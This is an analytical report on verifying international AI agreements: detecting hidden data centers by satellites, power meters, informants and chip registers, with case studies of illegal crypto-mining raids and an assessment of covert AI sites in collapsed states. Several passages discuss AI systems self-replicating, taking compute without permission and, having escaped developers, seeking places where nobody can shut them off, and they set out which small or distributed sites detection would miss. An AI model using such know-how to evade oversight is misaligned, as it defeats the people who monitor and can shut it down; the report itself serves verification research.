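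Most chips now in use are less efficient than that. By Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site by computing capacity, has 946 MW of IT power for 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 850 W each. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta needs about 830 W each. To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power use, an observer therefore needs to know roughly how old its chips are, which photographs of the roof don't show.

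The largest sites are meanwhile becoming easier to see. The 96 sites in the catalogue at that time averaged 157 MW of IT power, more than fifteen times the 10 MW limit. Epoch AI finds that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites grows by about 43% a year, close to the general figure of 40%. A company or country trying to build the world's most powerful AI site would therefore be very conspicuous, but one that needed only the capacity of a few years ago would use less power each year and so be harder to detect.

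Better training methods have a similar effect, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research institute RAND, concludes that no agreement could permanently prevent the misuse of a fixed amount of computing. It suggests that inspectors concentrate on the newest capabilities, which would give governments time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on making and buying chips could gain more time, but with considerable drawbacks.

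### What a treaty would have to find

How sensitive detection must be depends on what an agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training. Its limit on training, 10²⁴ calculations in total, is the strictest of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Three others set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

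The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach these limits. It assumes that each H100-equivalent achieves 40% of its peak of 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit calculations per second.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

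A limit of 10²⁷ mainly requires inspectors to find sites larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about what satellites can do today. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a site that fits in a shipping container could exceed the limit in five months. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would also monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100-equivalents, which draw perhaps 16 to 24 kW. No search from outside could find all of these groups, so the proposal relies on moving chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would not have to search for them.

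### Satellites, power meters and informants

Proposals for AI agreements differ on how much satellites can contribute. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list satellites among the methods a country can use without another's permission. They consider infrared images particularly promising because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. This is too hopeful, because satellites barely detect the warm air that carries most of the heat away. Scher and Thiergart rate both daylight and infrared satellite images as usable within a year, and suggest looking for buildings whose temperature varies little throughout the day. Baker and colleagues give satellites only a supporting role.

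Underwater sites would be even harder to detect from orbit. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that even a 150 to 200 MW site would rarely warm the surface enough for a satellite to detect, except in shallow, calm water. The ships that lay its power cables and maintain it would be more likely to reveal it, because few vessels can do this work and the hardware for large training runs needs frequent repairs.

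Wasil and colleagues propose measuring the energy that reaches a data center and converting it into an estimate of the calculations performed there. They warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The conversion also depends heavily on the age of the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha, 79 MW could correspond to either 40,000 or 111,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues would put power meters and other sensors inside known data centers to check that the computing the owner has declared accounts for all the equipment's activity. This could expose undeclared jobs at those data centers but would not help find undeclared sites.

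Informants could help find sites of any size, and using them requires no new technology. Wasil and colleagues want governments to protect and pay people who report violations. They cite the US financial regulator as a precedent, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch later shared $83 million, after a $415 million settlement in 2016. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with staff, since a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors.

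Iran's experience supports this approach somewhat, as the public reported 39% of the mining farms that inspectors found. However, many of those farms caused voltage problems for their neighbours, which a well-built data center with its own substation would not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of informants as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Small sites are also harder to find this way, since they employ fewer people who could talk.

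Baker and colleagues add that an agreement is only about as strong as its least effective check, because a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. Excellent monitoring of declared data centers would do little good if hidden ones were easy to run.

### Counting chips

Chip records avoid some of these difficulties because they start at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. Each new chip could therefore be tracked under an agreement from production to a monitored data center. As a cruder check, Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records to look for a region that imports many more AI chips than its declared sites could use.

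Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced.

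They treat that million chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is very loose. At 1 kW each, a million chips would draw 1,000 MW, about as much as the largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue, but they could also be spread across a hundred 10 MW sites. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how many chips China could divert in the year before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) quotes the range as 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. That share of today's 20.2 million chips would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000, enough for 2 to 28 sites of 10,000 chips each. The group made the estimate for a future agreement, when there would be many more chips, and says its members had different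 intuitions about covert projects.

Random checks could make a chip register much more effective. If an owner has registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. That chance is the same whether the moved chips sit in one large hall or a hundred containers, because it depends on the share of chips moved.

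A missing chip could also have failed and been scrapped, so inspectors would need disposal records. The check covers only registered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement reliably tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. That search would still depend on images, electricity records and informants.

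## Power and illegal mining where governments have lost control

Iranian and Malaysian inspectors can find mining farms of 60 to 90 kW because a power company reads meters, neighbours have somebody to call and police can enter buildings. A government that loses control of a territory loses most of these advantages, but the farms' physical traces remain, and a few become easier to notice. The best evidence comes from raids on illegal cryptocurrency mines in Libya, Abkhazia, northern Kosovo and the Mexican state of Puebla. Police could still reach at least some of the farms in each place, so none of the four is a case of complete state collapse.

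### Which signs improve and which disappear

Demand for electricity usually falls when a state fails, because factories close, people leave and power stations run short of fuel. If a district draws 20 MW at 4 a.m., a hidden mining farm using 1 MW of that is 5% of the load and easy to overlook. If everyone else's demand drops to 3 MW, the same farm is 25% of the load. Substation staff should easily notice it, provided the meter works and they are still being paid.

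| Sign | What gets easier | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical load | A steady consumer has fewer neighbours like it | Meters go unread, and power cuts interrupt the load |
| Night light | A lit yard stands out in a dark district | Private generators and batteries light other places too |
| Heat | Fewer cold stores and factories are running | Generators add hot spots |
| Cooling equipment | Little other construction is under way | Analysts have no permits or plans to compare with an image |
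| Bills and registers | Nothing | Records go out of date or disappear |
| Neighbours' reports | Machinery is easier to hear when little else runs | Reporting a farm can be dangerous |

For an observer abroad, the main gain is fewer false alarms. In the earlier example of a two-test search, about 1,800 of nearly 1,900 alarms came from cold stores, telephone exchanges and similar buildings. If nine-tenths of those buildings had shut down, about 270 alarms would remain, and 8 of them would be real. But the observer would have nobody there to check the 270, and the instruments would be no more sensitive.

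Power rationing makes it harder to find a mining farm by its constant load. Parts of Libya had power cuts of more than 14 hours a day in July 2026 (Sio and Ertima, 2026, *Libyan army secures Mellitah complex as gas supplies resume after protest shutdown*). A farm on an ordinary feeder there would have lost power during the cuts, so its load would have come and gone with everyone else's. An owner who wants to mine around the clock needs a generator or a line that the utility spares from the cuts, such as one serving a hospital, an oil terminal or a barracks. Few lines are spared, so a utility that still controls its own switches could begin its search with them.

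### Generators, fuel and solar panels

People make their own electricity when the grid fails. In Syrian cities, private operators run neighbourhood diesel generators and sell the power to nearby homes. In Yemen, many families bought solar panels and small batteries after the public grid largely stopped working in 2015.

Generators are loud and hot and need regular fuel deliveries, but one more is hard to notice on a street that already has several. Solar panels mainly affect the night-light images. A street with panels and batteries may be lit in the evening without drawing any power from the substation, yet look abandoned when the satellites pass at about 1:30 a.m. Light was already a poor guide to electricity consumption in Crimea, where the grid was damaged but still working, and it is probably a worse one where much of the power never passes through a grid.

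Fuel is a more useful clue to a large site. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good generator turns about 38% of it into electricity. A 1 MW site would burn about 6,300 litres a day, or one 30,000-litre tanker every five days, and a 10 MW site would need two tankers a day. Because the generators also produce waste heat, the site would give off about 2.6 MW of heat for each megawatt of electricity, some of it in exhaust gas at several hundred degrees.

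Running the same 1 MW site on solar power would take about 4.8 MW of panels, assuming each kilowatt of panels yields 5 kilowatt-hours a day. The panels would cover about 24,000 square metres, more than three football pitches, and the site would need large batteries for the night. A new array of that size would be visible even in free satellite images with 10 m pixels. A single mining machine would need about 17 kW of panels, far more than a typical household system provides.

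These alternatives are also expensive. At $1 a litre, diesel power costs about 26 cents per kilowatt-hour, so one 3.5 kW machine would burn $22 of fuel a day. A miner could afford this only with very cheap or stolen fuel. Illegal mining therefore tends to appear where the state is too weak to collect payment but the grid still delivers power for much of the day.

### Libya: cheap power and implausible megawatts

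Libya has two rival governments and some of the cheapest electricity in the world. *Blame It on the Bitcoin*, Yousef's article for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price as low as $0.004 per kilowatt-hour, a fortieth of the American average, and adds that many Libyans do not pay their bills. At that price, a 3.5 kW machine costs about 34 cents a day to run.

The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025) repeats an estimate that mining uses 0.855 terawatt-hours a year, about 2% of Libya's electricity output. That is an average load of 98 MW. It also cites much larger figures from Prime Minister Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, who has spoken of 1,000 to 1,500 MW "per operation", and from a director at the state electricity company, who has spoken of more than 2,000 MW "per transaction".

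Neither official figure can be right as stated. A single mining farm of 1,000 MW would hold nearly 300,000 machines and be as large as the world's biggest AI data centers. A transaction has no load in megawatts. The officials may have meant all Libyan mining together. But if 0.855 terawatt-hours is 2% of Libya's output, the country generates about 4,900 MW on average, and the officials' figures would mean that mining takes between a fifth and two-fifths of it.

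The lower estimate, 98 MW, is more plausible but does not seem to be a measurement. It may come from multiplying bitcoin's worldwide consumption by Libya's share of the world's bitcoin mining, which was about 0.6% in 2021. Yousef puts worldwide consumption at 97 terawatt-hours a year, which would give Libya 0.58 terawatt-hours, or 66 MW, so reaching 98 MW would take a higher world total. If the estimate was calculated this way, it depends on a share that is now five years old.

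In June 2023 the authorities detained 50 Chinese nationals at a farm in Zliten, east of Tripoli. The New Arab later reported that they seized an estimated 100,000 devices, which would draw 350 MW at 3.5 kW each, or 130 MW if all of them were old 1.3 kW machines. Either the count is wrong or the national estimate is far too low. The New Arab's report from the time, *Libya says arrests 50 Chinese in crackdown on crypto mining*, gives no number but describes a prosecutors' video of windowless buildings with dozens of industrial fans and large quantities of hardware.

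Prosecutors announced a raid on a second farm that week. The New Arab's *10 Chinese nationals arrested in Libya crypto-mine raid* (2023) places it in a disused iron factory in Zliten, while the article on the 50 arrests places a farm with 10 Chinese operators in the port of Misrata. In November 2025, nine people received three-year prison sentences for mining inside a steel factory, also in Zliten. Factories suit miners because they already have heavy electrical connections and are expected to use a lot of power. None of these reports explains what first led the authorities to the farms.

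In a raid in Benghazi in April 2024, the authorities seized more than 1,000 mining machines that reportedly earned $45,000 a month, or about $45 each. A 3.5 kW machine uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours a month, which would cost about $400 at American prices but $10 in Libya. Miners there can therefore still make money with equipment that isn't worth running where power costs more.

There is less evidence about who protects the farms. Yousef writes that some analysts have traced mining to buildings that house government offices. Libyan Express' *Libya's crypto boom goes underground* reports growing involvement by armed factions, but it also presents the figure of 1,000 to 1,500 MW per site as fact, so its other claims need independent support. Nadia Mohammed, a legal expert in Tripoli, told The New Arab that most operations are in fortified compounds and that new operations appear faster than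 the authorities can dismantle them.

The raids have not ended the blackouts, which have other causes. Yousef notes that generating capacity has declined since 2013 and covers only two-thirds of peak summer demand. Mining, at 98 MW, would account for a small part of that gap.

### Abkhazia: the machines moved into homes

Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and only Russia and a few other countries recognise it as a state. It has its own government, police and power company, Chernomorenergo, but little money. Its electricity comes mainly from the Inguri dam, whose output it shares with Georgia. JAMnews' *Russia provides Abkhazia with additional free electricity for February* reports that Abkhazia receives 40% of the dam's output and that Russia covers part of the winter shortage for free.

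Mining grew quickly in Abkhazia because power cost about half a US cent per kilowatt-hour. TRT World's *Bitcoin miners blamed for energy crisis in Abkhazia*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation report from 2021, cites an economy ministry estimate of at least 625 farms in a territory of about 240,000 people. A miner named Inal and two friends spent $20,000 on 50 processors and installed them in an abandoned house near the capital, Sukhumi. They earned almost $5,000 a month until blackouts and a police crackdown made them stop.

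The government has since banned mining completely, but in November 2026 Chernomorenergo calculated that nearly 13,000 machines were running every day, according to Caucasian Knot's *Власти Абхазии не смогли победить нелегальный майнинг* (2026). Abkhazia-Inform's *Обнаружена майнинг-ферма* (2026) reports that a farm police raided that March had 49 machines and a load of about 162 kW, or 3.3 kW each. At that rate, 13,000 machines would draw roughly 43 MW, about 16% of the territory's average load.

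The machines would use about 375 million kilowatt-hours in a year. Chernomorenergo's director expects a shortage of 500 to 650 million kilowatt-hours in 2026–27, according to Interfax's *В Абхазии постепенно восстанавливают электроснабжение* (2026). But the shortage comes mainly in autumn and winter, when the dam's water level is low. In half a year the machines would use about 190 million kilowatt-hours, roughly a third of the expected shortage.

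Winter heating is a competing explanation for the rest. Interfax notes that Abkhazia has no gas supply or central heating, so demand jumps in cold weather and overloads the lines. Caucasian Knot adds in a separate report on the March raid, *Майнинг-ферма обнаружена в Абхазии*, that the company's own data do not clearly show that mining caused the crisis.

The balancing method that works on a well-metered feeder is unlikely to work in Abkhazia. Sputnik Abkhazia's *Экономия и модернизация* (2026) reports that the 63,000 installed meters cover only 65% of customers. The network is also in very poor condition. The energy minister, Dzhansukh Nanba, put 2024 losses at 25 to 27%, according to OC Media. On a feeder that receives 5 MW, that is about 1.3 MW. A farm like the one police found in March would draw only an eighth of that, and engineers could not distinguish it from the effects of bad wiring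 and unmetered homes.

Police found that farm in a concrete outbuilding on a private plot in the Ochamchira district, with an industrial transformer illegally connected to the grid. Two raids in early November 2026 were smaller. Customs officers and police took nine machines from a citrus farm in Pitsunda, only four of them running, and officers took 11 from an outbuilding at a house in Sukhumi. It isn't clear from the reports what led to any of these raids, though police run a hotline for tips.

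The company's head of sales, Said Blabba, says inspectors have found no large farms because the equipment has moved into private homes, which they cannot enter without a court's permission. This ordinary legal safeguard is not evidence of corruption, though there may be some corruption too. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* links to an earlier report about a large farm whose owner was said to be an "influential person".

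Enforcement has had some effect, though its size is uncertain. JAMnews reports that Abkhazia cut its electricity consumption from 3.0 to 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours. If mining explained the whole fall, about 20,000 fewer machines would be running. Caucasus Watch's *Separatist Abkhazia Strengthens Fight Against Cryptocurrency Mining* (2025) reports far fewer machines: 2,059 identified in 2024 and 93 seized in early 2025. Some owners may have switched off or moved their machines before anyone came, and power cuts of up to 12 hours a day also reduce consumption. Seized machines fill a government warehouse because officials need a court order to destroy them.

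### Northern Kosovo: electricity without bills

Four mostly Serb municipalities in northern Kosovo paid nothing for electricity for about 25 years after the 1999 war. The government in Pristina had limited authority there, and Kosovo and Serbia disagreed about who should supply and bill the area. In January 2022, RFE/RL reported Pristina's estimate that the unpaid power cost about 12 million euros a year.

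Prishtina Insight spoke to a miner in the capital whose five-card machine used up to 150 euros of electricity a month and earned up to 300. In the north, where the power company could not bill its customers, the miner would have kept the whole 300. Residents there said owners were renting out premises for mining at 500 to 1,000 euros a month. The miners' main protection was thus political. Without billing, the company had no commercial records that would show who used too much.

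Kosovo's government banned mining on 4 January 2022, during an energy crisis, and by 12 January police had seized nearly 430 devices. Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022) describes the largest seizure, of 272 machines in the town of Leposavic. Taylor reported on the Albanian news site Exit that, according to the finance minister, the seized equipment used as much power as 500 homes, worth up to 120,000 euros a month.

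If the minister meant the Leposavic machines, the cost is believable. At 3.5 kW each, they would draw 950 kW and use about 695,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which implies a price of 17 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Imported power could easily have cost that much that winter. The comparison with 500 homes is accurate only if each home draws nearly 2 kW on average, as it might with electric heating in January. No one appears to have published a measured load for all mining in the north.

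In Zubin Potok, another of the four municipalities, residents went to the police after repeated electrical problems ruined their household appliances, according to Euronews Albania's *Police confiscate cryptocurrency production equipment in Zubin Potok*. Police found 11 machines in a house whose owner was away and visited only occasionally from Belgrade. At 3.5 kW each, the machines would have drawn less than 40 kW. In Pristina, the capital, the power company found dozens of machines after a tip-off, but it also had paying customers and working meters there.

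Police seized nearly 200 more devices in the north in April 2023. According to an adviser to the economy minister cited by bne IntelliNews, confiscations in the north had saved the state about 2 million euros a year in electricity. That would be a sixth of the earlier estimate for all unpaid power. Kosovo and Serbia's energy suppliers later settled the billing dispute, and RFE/RL's *Kosovo Unplugged* predicted that the end of free power would hurt mining. Regular billing also gives the supplier customer records to compare with the load on each feeder.

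### Puebla: noise first, then a thermal drone

Tlaola is a municipality in the Sierra Norte, a forested mountain area in Puebla. The Mexican state still functions there, but several armed groups operate in the region. On 6 September 2026 the state security ministry announced the discovery of a mining farm at a property called El Beneficio. TV Azteca's *300 máquinas e internet satelital* (2026) lists about 300 running graphics cards, a transformer, 80 medium-voltage terminals and eight satellite internet antennas.

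The Business Times' *Hidden crypto farm in Mexican mountains puts spotlight on cartel funding*, a Reuters report, says that noise and power demand far beyond what the surrounding villages needed led police to the building. Two residents told Reuters they could hear the whirring from a kilometre away. The nearest village was about two kilometres away, so villagers would not have discovered the farm just by going about their daily lives there. Excélsior's *Delincuencia pasa del huachicol a las criptomonedas en Sierra Norte de Puebla* adds that marines used drones in the operation that located the farm.

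The first count, of 300 graphics cards, was far too low. Excélsior reports that after a full search the authorities had 1,032 mining machines, five transformers, three satellite antennas, a microwave antenna and a shotgun. It describes the machines as ASICs, the specialised chips used for bitcoin. At a few hundred watts each, the graphics cards would draw roughly 100 kW, while 1,032 modern ASIC machines would draw 3.6 MW. The five transformers suggest that the actual load was well above 100 kW, but there is no published measurement.

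Investigators are also looking into whether the farm stole electricity from a nearby hydroelectric dam. Police had found three similar farms near the dam in 2025, and Crónica's *Localizan y desmantelan segunda granja de criptomonedas en Tlaola, Puebla* (2026) mentions four suspected points of electricity theft in the neighbouring municipality that January. David Saucedo, a security analyst, told Reuters that a farm like this would need the backing of a well-financed group such as a cartel. But Info7's *Desmantelan presunta fábrica de criptomonedas en Puebla* noted in September that the authorities had not confirmed theft or a link to organised crime, and had not reported any arrests.

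The navy detected the second farm on follow-up drone flights over the area, which recorded a heat signature like El Beneficio's at La Gallera, a property 4.3 km away. Cuarto Poder's *Aseguran 50 equipos de criptomonedas al ejecutar cateo* reports, citing the navy, that federal security staff and prosecutors then confirmed the location and that equipment was there. N+'s *Catean Predio en Puebla y Hallan 50 Equipos para Minería de Criptomonedas* (2026) dates the raid to 5 November. Officers arrested one man and seized a three-phase electrical installation, cooling systems, a satellite connection and 50 machines containing 100 graphics cards.

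With two cards each, the 50 machines probably drew only 30 to 40 kW. A drone found them, but a farm that small is far beyond what any thermal satellite could pick out in a search. The known farm had narrowed the search. A circle with a radius of 4.3 km covers 58 square kilometres, which a small drone could survey in about 29 hours of flying at the rate given earlier. Forested mountains also contain few other warm buildings. The navy has not said how many other warm spots its crews checked before finding the farm.

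Infobae's *Desmantelan otra granja de criptomonedas en Puebla* (2026) reports that there is no evidence yet that the same people ran both farms. Its list of seized items includes 1,031 "crypto-assets", which looks like a garbled version of the 1,032 machines from the first farm.

### What the record of raids leaves out

Power was nearly free in Libya, Abkhazia and northern Kosovo, and may have been stolen in Puebla. Local protection is harder to establish and varied by place. Northern Kosovo had a political dispute over billing, and Abkhazia has legal limits on searching homes. Armed backing in Libya and Puebla remains mostly an allegation. The table compares seven of the raids, with loads calculated at 3.5 kW per machine unless the text above gives a better figure.

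| Site | Machines | Load | First sign reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benghazi, Libya, 2024 | Over 1,000 | About 3.5 MW | None |
| Ochamchira district, Abkhazia, 2026 | 49 | 162 kW | None |
| Sukhumi, Abkhazia, 2026 | 11 | About 40 kW | None |
| Leposavic, Kosovo, 2022 | 272 | About 950 kW | None |
| Zubin Potok, Kosovo | 11 | About 40 kW | Neighbours' damaged appliances |
| El Beneficio, Puebla, 2026 | 1,032 | Up to 3.6 MW | Noise and power use |
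| La Gallera, Puebla, 2026 | 50 | 30–40 kW | Heat seen from a drone |

Only three of the seven cases have a reported first sign, and two of those signs came from people on the ground. Counting the Pristina tip-off, people on the ground provided three of four. This fits the larger Iranian record, in which public reports were the main source of discoveries, but four cases are a very small sample.

The record is also biased, because it contains only farms that somebody found and was willing to raid. If a region had 50 farms near villages and 50 inside compounds that police cannot enter, and police found 40% of the first group and 2% of the second, their records would show 20 farms near villages and one in a compound. A reader would conclude that miners prefer villages and that neighbours are very good at detecting farms, although 79 of the 100 farms would still be running.

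Abkhazia gives some idea of how many mining machines official counts may miss. Its power company estimated that 13,000 machines were running in late 2026, more than six times the number the authorities identified in all of 2024. The estimate could be too high, since the company has not explained its calculation and other unbilled consumption may have inflated it. Even if the true number were half that, most of the machines would be in places inspectors had not reached.

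Large sites may be over- or under-represented in the record. A 5 MW farm makes more noise and overloads more equipment than a 50 kW one, so more people should notice it. But it also earns enough to pay guards or officials, and may have its own high-voltage connection that causes the neighbours no trouble. Territories where police don't conduct raids are missing from the record, whether or not they contain mining farms.

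The cases provide even less evidence about satellites. No report credits a satellite with a discovery, but none mentions a failed satellite search. El Beneficio, at up to 3.6 MW, would have been a fairly good target because it stood alone in a forest. But in a compact building, that load would warm a Landsat pixel by about 0.7 °C, which is less than the temperature error that an ordinary error in the roof's emissivity can cause.

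## Could covert AI computing in a collapsed state be found this way?

A deliberate search of a collapsed state would probably detect a 10 MW AI site, though analysts might mistake it for something else. It would almost certainly miss a 100 kW site. Both judgements rest partly on inference, because there is no known case of covert AI computing in such a place. The scenario is also less likely than it may sound, because in the known cases where AI systems obtained computing power without permission, they took it from machines that were already running, which leaves no new site to find.

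### Five premises

The claim that power, heat and light would give a hidden AI site away depends on five premises:

1. The computing needs a lot of power in one place.
2. That power leaves a sign that differs from the surroundings.
3. Somebody is collecting suitable data about the area.
4. An analyst can tell the site from a mining farm, a pumping station or a generator plant.
5. Somebody can check on the ground.

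A search fails if any of these conditions is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the search would succeed about a third of the time.

Training a large new model needs concentrated power because thousands of chips must work on one job for weeks. Running a finished model takes far less. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could copy themselves to other machines without human help. One of the models, which anyone can download, ran on two Nvidia H100 chips, and two smaller ones each ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Two H100s and their share of a server draw 2 to 3 kW, less than one mining machine. A hundred such copies would draw 200 to 300 kW, but if they worked on separate tasks, they could run in a hundred different buildings.

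Training is also becoming less tied to one place. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that lets groups of chips train a model together while exchanging much less data than usual. In tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters, it worked about as well as ordinary training. The largest version of Llama 3 has about a hundred times as many parameters, so these tests don't show that anyone could train a leading model this way.

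The second premise is more likely to hold in a collapsed state than elsewhere, because few other large consumers are still running. Diesel generators would also add heat, some of it through exhaust stacks much hotter than a server hall's vents. However, nobody appears to have tested how reliably a satellite search would detect such stacks.

Free satellite data cover almost every country, but at low resolution. Covering a whole country with images sharp enough to show cooling fans would cost millions of dollars, and the images would miss anything built after they were taken. A collapsed state also has few of the permits and company announcements that led Epoch AI to most of the sites in its catalogue.

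Surveillance aircraft may have easier access to a collapsed state. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a government can refuse to let such aircraft over its territory. A collapsed state often can't enforce a refusal, although armed groups may still shoot at drones.

Telling an AI site from a mining farm is probably the weakest step, because weak states attract illegal mining. Suppose a territory has 50 mining farms of about 1 MW and one AI site of the same size. If an analyst recognises one of these 51 sites as computing, the chance that it is the AI site is only about 2%. A clue that is ten times as common at AI sites as at mining farms, such as unusually dense cooling, would raise the chance to about 17%.

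Even correctly identifying a site would not show who controlled it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to establish who was responsible. A photograph of a generator yard would look the same whether the customer was a company, an armed group or an AI system paying through intermediaries.

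The last premise fails wherever nobody can safely visit. Local residents may know about the site but have no one to tell, or have good reason to keep quiet. Foreign governments could send drones, agents or soldiers, but they would need strong evidence first, since a mistaken raid might destroy the generators of a hospital or a telephone exchange. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address what should happen after detection. This gap is serious in a collapsed state, where there may be no authority able to close the site.

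### Four sites, from 100 kW to 100 MW

The table applies the premises to four sizes of site, assuming the owner has made no special effort to hide the site. Deliberate disguise would make detection less likely at every size.

| Load | Likely power source | Best sign | Likely confusions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | One generator, or the local grid | A tip, or a record of chip deliveries | Shops, clinics, phone masts, small mining farms | Almost certainly missed from outside |
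| 1 MW | Several generators, or a large solar array | New generators or panels in daylight images | Mining farms, hospitals, pumping stations, military camps | Possibly noticed, rarely identified |
| 10 MW | A gas field, a dam or a surviving power station | Cooling equipment beside a power source | Large mining farms, cement works, a town's power plant | Probably noticed, identification uncertain |
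| 100 MW | A large power station of its own | Construction work and high-voltage lines | Refineries, metal smelters, ordinary power stations | Very likely noticed during construction |

The 100 kW verdict is the best supported. A site of this size, with 70 to 100 H100-equivalents, looks like ordinary commercial premises from above. Joshua Clymer's classifier missed all four of the small data centers in its sample, and the smallest of those drew five times as much power. Raids on mining farms of similar size mostly began with people on the ground, or with a drone already searching a small area. It is a safe inference that the same would be true in a collapsed state, because satellite images would be no sharper there. The generator would burn about 630 litres of diesel a day, too little to stand out among a town's other fuel deliveries.

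The verdict on a 1 MW site is mostly inference. A collapsed state has fewer of the hospitals, hotels and supermarkets that such a site resembles, and the site would need either regular fuel deliveries or a large solar array. An analyst comparing images of the same district from different years could well notice the array or a new row of generators. But a mining farm, an aid agency or a waterworks could also use either, so the analyst would need a tip or a delivery record to tell what the site was.

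The classifier's success with ordinary data centers is some evidence that an observer would notice a 10 MW site, but applying that result to a collapsed state is an inference. The main reason for optimism is that few power sources large enough for such a site would still be working. A gas generator, for example, would burn about 60,000 cubic metres of gas a day. An observer could list the working dams, gas fields and power stations, of which there might be a few dozen, and look for unexplained buildings beside each one. That is much easier than searching every building in the country. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a large mining farm would still be likely to cause a false alarm.

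A 100 MW site would be very hard to miss. Running it on diesel would take 21 tankers a day, so it would probably need a large power station. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply around 100 MW of electricity or more, which might make covert generation possible. But only a few governments have such reactors, and they are very unlikely to put one in a territory they don't control.

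Outside analysts have followed the construction of many sites this large, which supports this verdict. But the owners had announced nearly all of those sites, so it is again an inference that a search would succeed without an announcement.

### Why anyone would choose such a place

Cheap or stolen electricity attracts miners to weak states, but it matters much less for AI. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting an H100 costs about $2.50 to $4 an hour. Running the chip on diesel power at 26 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost 26 to 39 cents an hour, or roughly a tenth of the rent. An owner of AI chips, unlike a miner, could therefore afford to run them on diesel almost anywhere. Free electricity would save too little to justify moving valuable equipment into a war zone.

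The better reason to hide AI computing in a collapsed state is the lack of control. Such a state has no inspectors, no courts that can order a shutdown and often no utility that checks its meters. Its government may not have signed an international agreement on AI, or may be unable to enforce one. Armed groups in several weak states may already protect mining farms, and could do the same for other paying customers. An AI system that had escaped its developers and was trying to keep running would also have a reason to prefer a place where nobody could legally switch it off.

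But most groups that might want hidden computing have better options than a collapsed state. A government that wanted to break an agreement could put the chips on its own territory, where it controls the police, the grid and the repair staff. Teague and colleagues, who studied underwater data centers, judge that hidden sites on land would be easier to maintain than sites at sea. The same reasoning favours land controlled by the chips' owner over land controlled by a militia. The remaining candidates are criminals, armed factions, companies evading the rules at home and, more speculatively, AI systems with money and human helpers.

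### Chips, fuel, links and repairs

The chips would have to come from abroad. New AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so 1,000 of them would be worth tens of millions, and the site's own guards might steal them. A training site also needs a lot of networking equipment. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 chips that uses 292 large network switches, each with precisely arranged cables. A collapsed state would have little other use for such equipment, so the shipments would be conspicuous to anyone tracking them.

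Chip records are less useful for small sites. Air and colleagues note that their two smaller models fit on high-end gaming cards, which shops sell in large numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and a register of AI chips would normally omit them too.

Fuel is affordable but hard to deliver. A 10 MW site would need two tankers a day, which would have to pass every checkpoint on the road from the depot, and each armed group along the way could stop them or charge for passage. With every delivery, more people would also learn that somebody there uses a lot of power.

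The data connection to the outside world is less of an obstacle. The files of the largest model that Air and colleagues copied total about 119 gigabytes, which could be downloaded over a 100-megabit-per-second connection in under three hours. After that, answering questions in text transfers very little data. Most of the traffic in a large training run stays inside the building, and the training data could arrive on disks.

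Repairs are the most serious practical problem for large training runs. The most detailed public figures come from Meta's training of the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024. According to Teague and colleagues, the run used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. That is one interruption for every 2,100 chip-days. The next table applies this rate to training runs of other sizes, although newer chips may fail more or less often.

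| H100s working on one job | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| 100 | One every three weeks |
| 1,000 | One every two days |
| 10,000 | Nearly five a day |
| 100,000 | About 47 a day |

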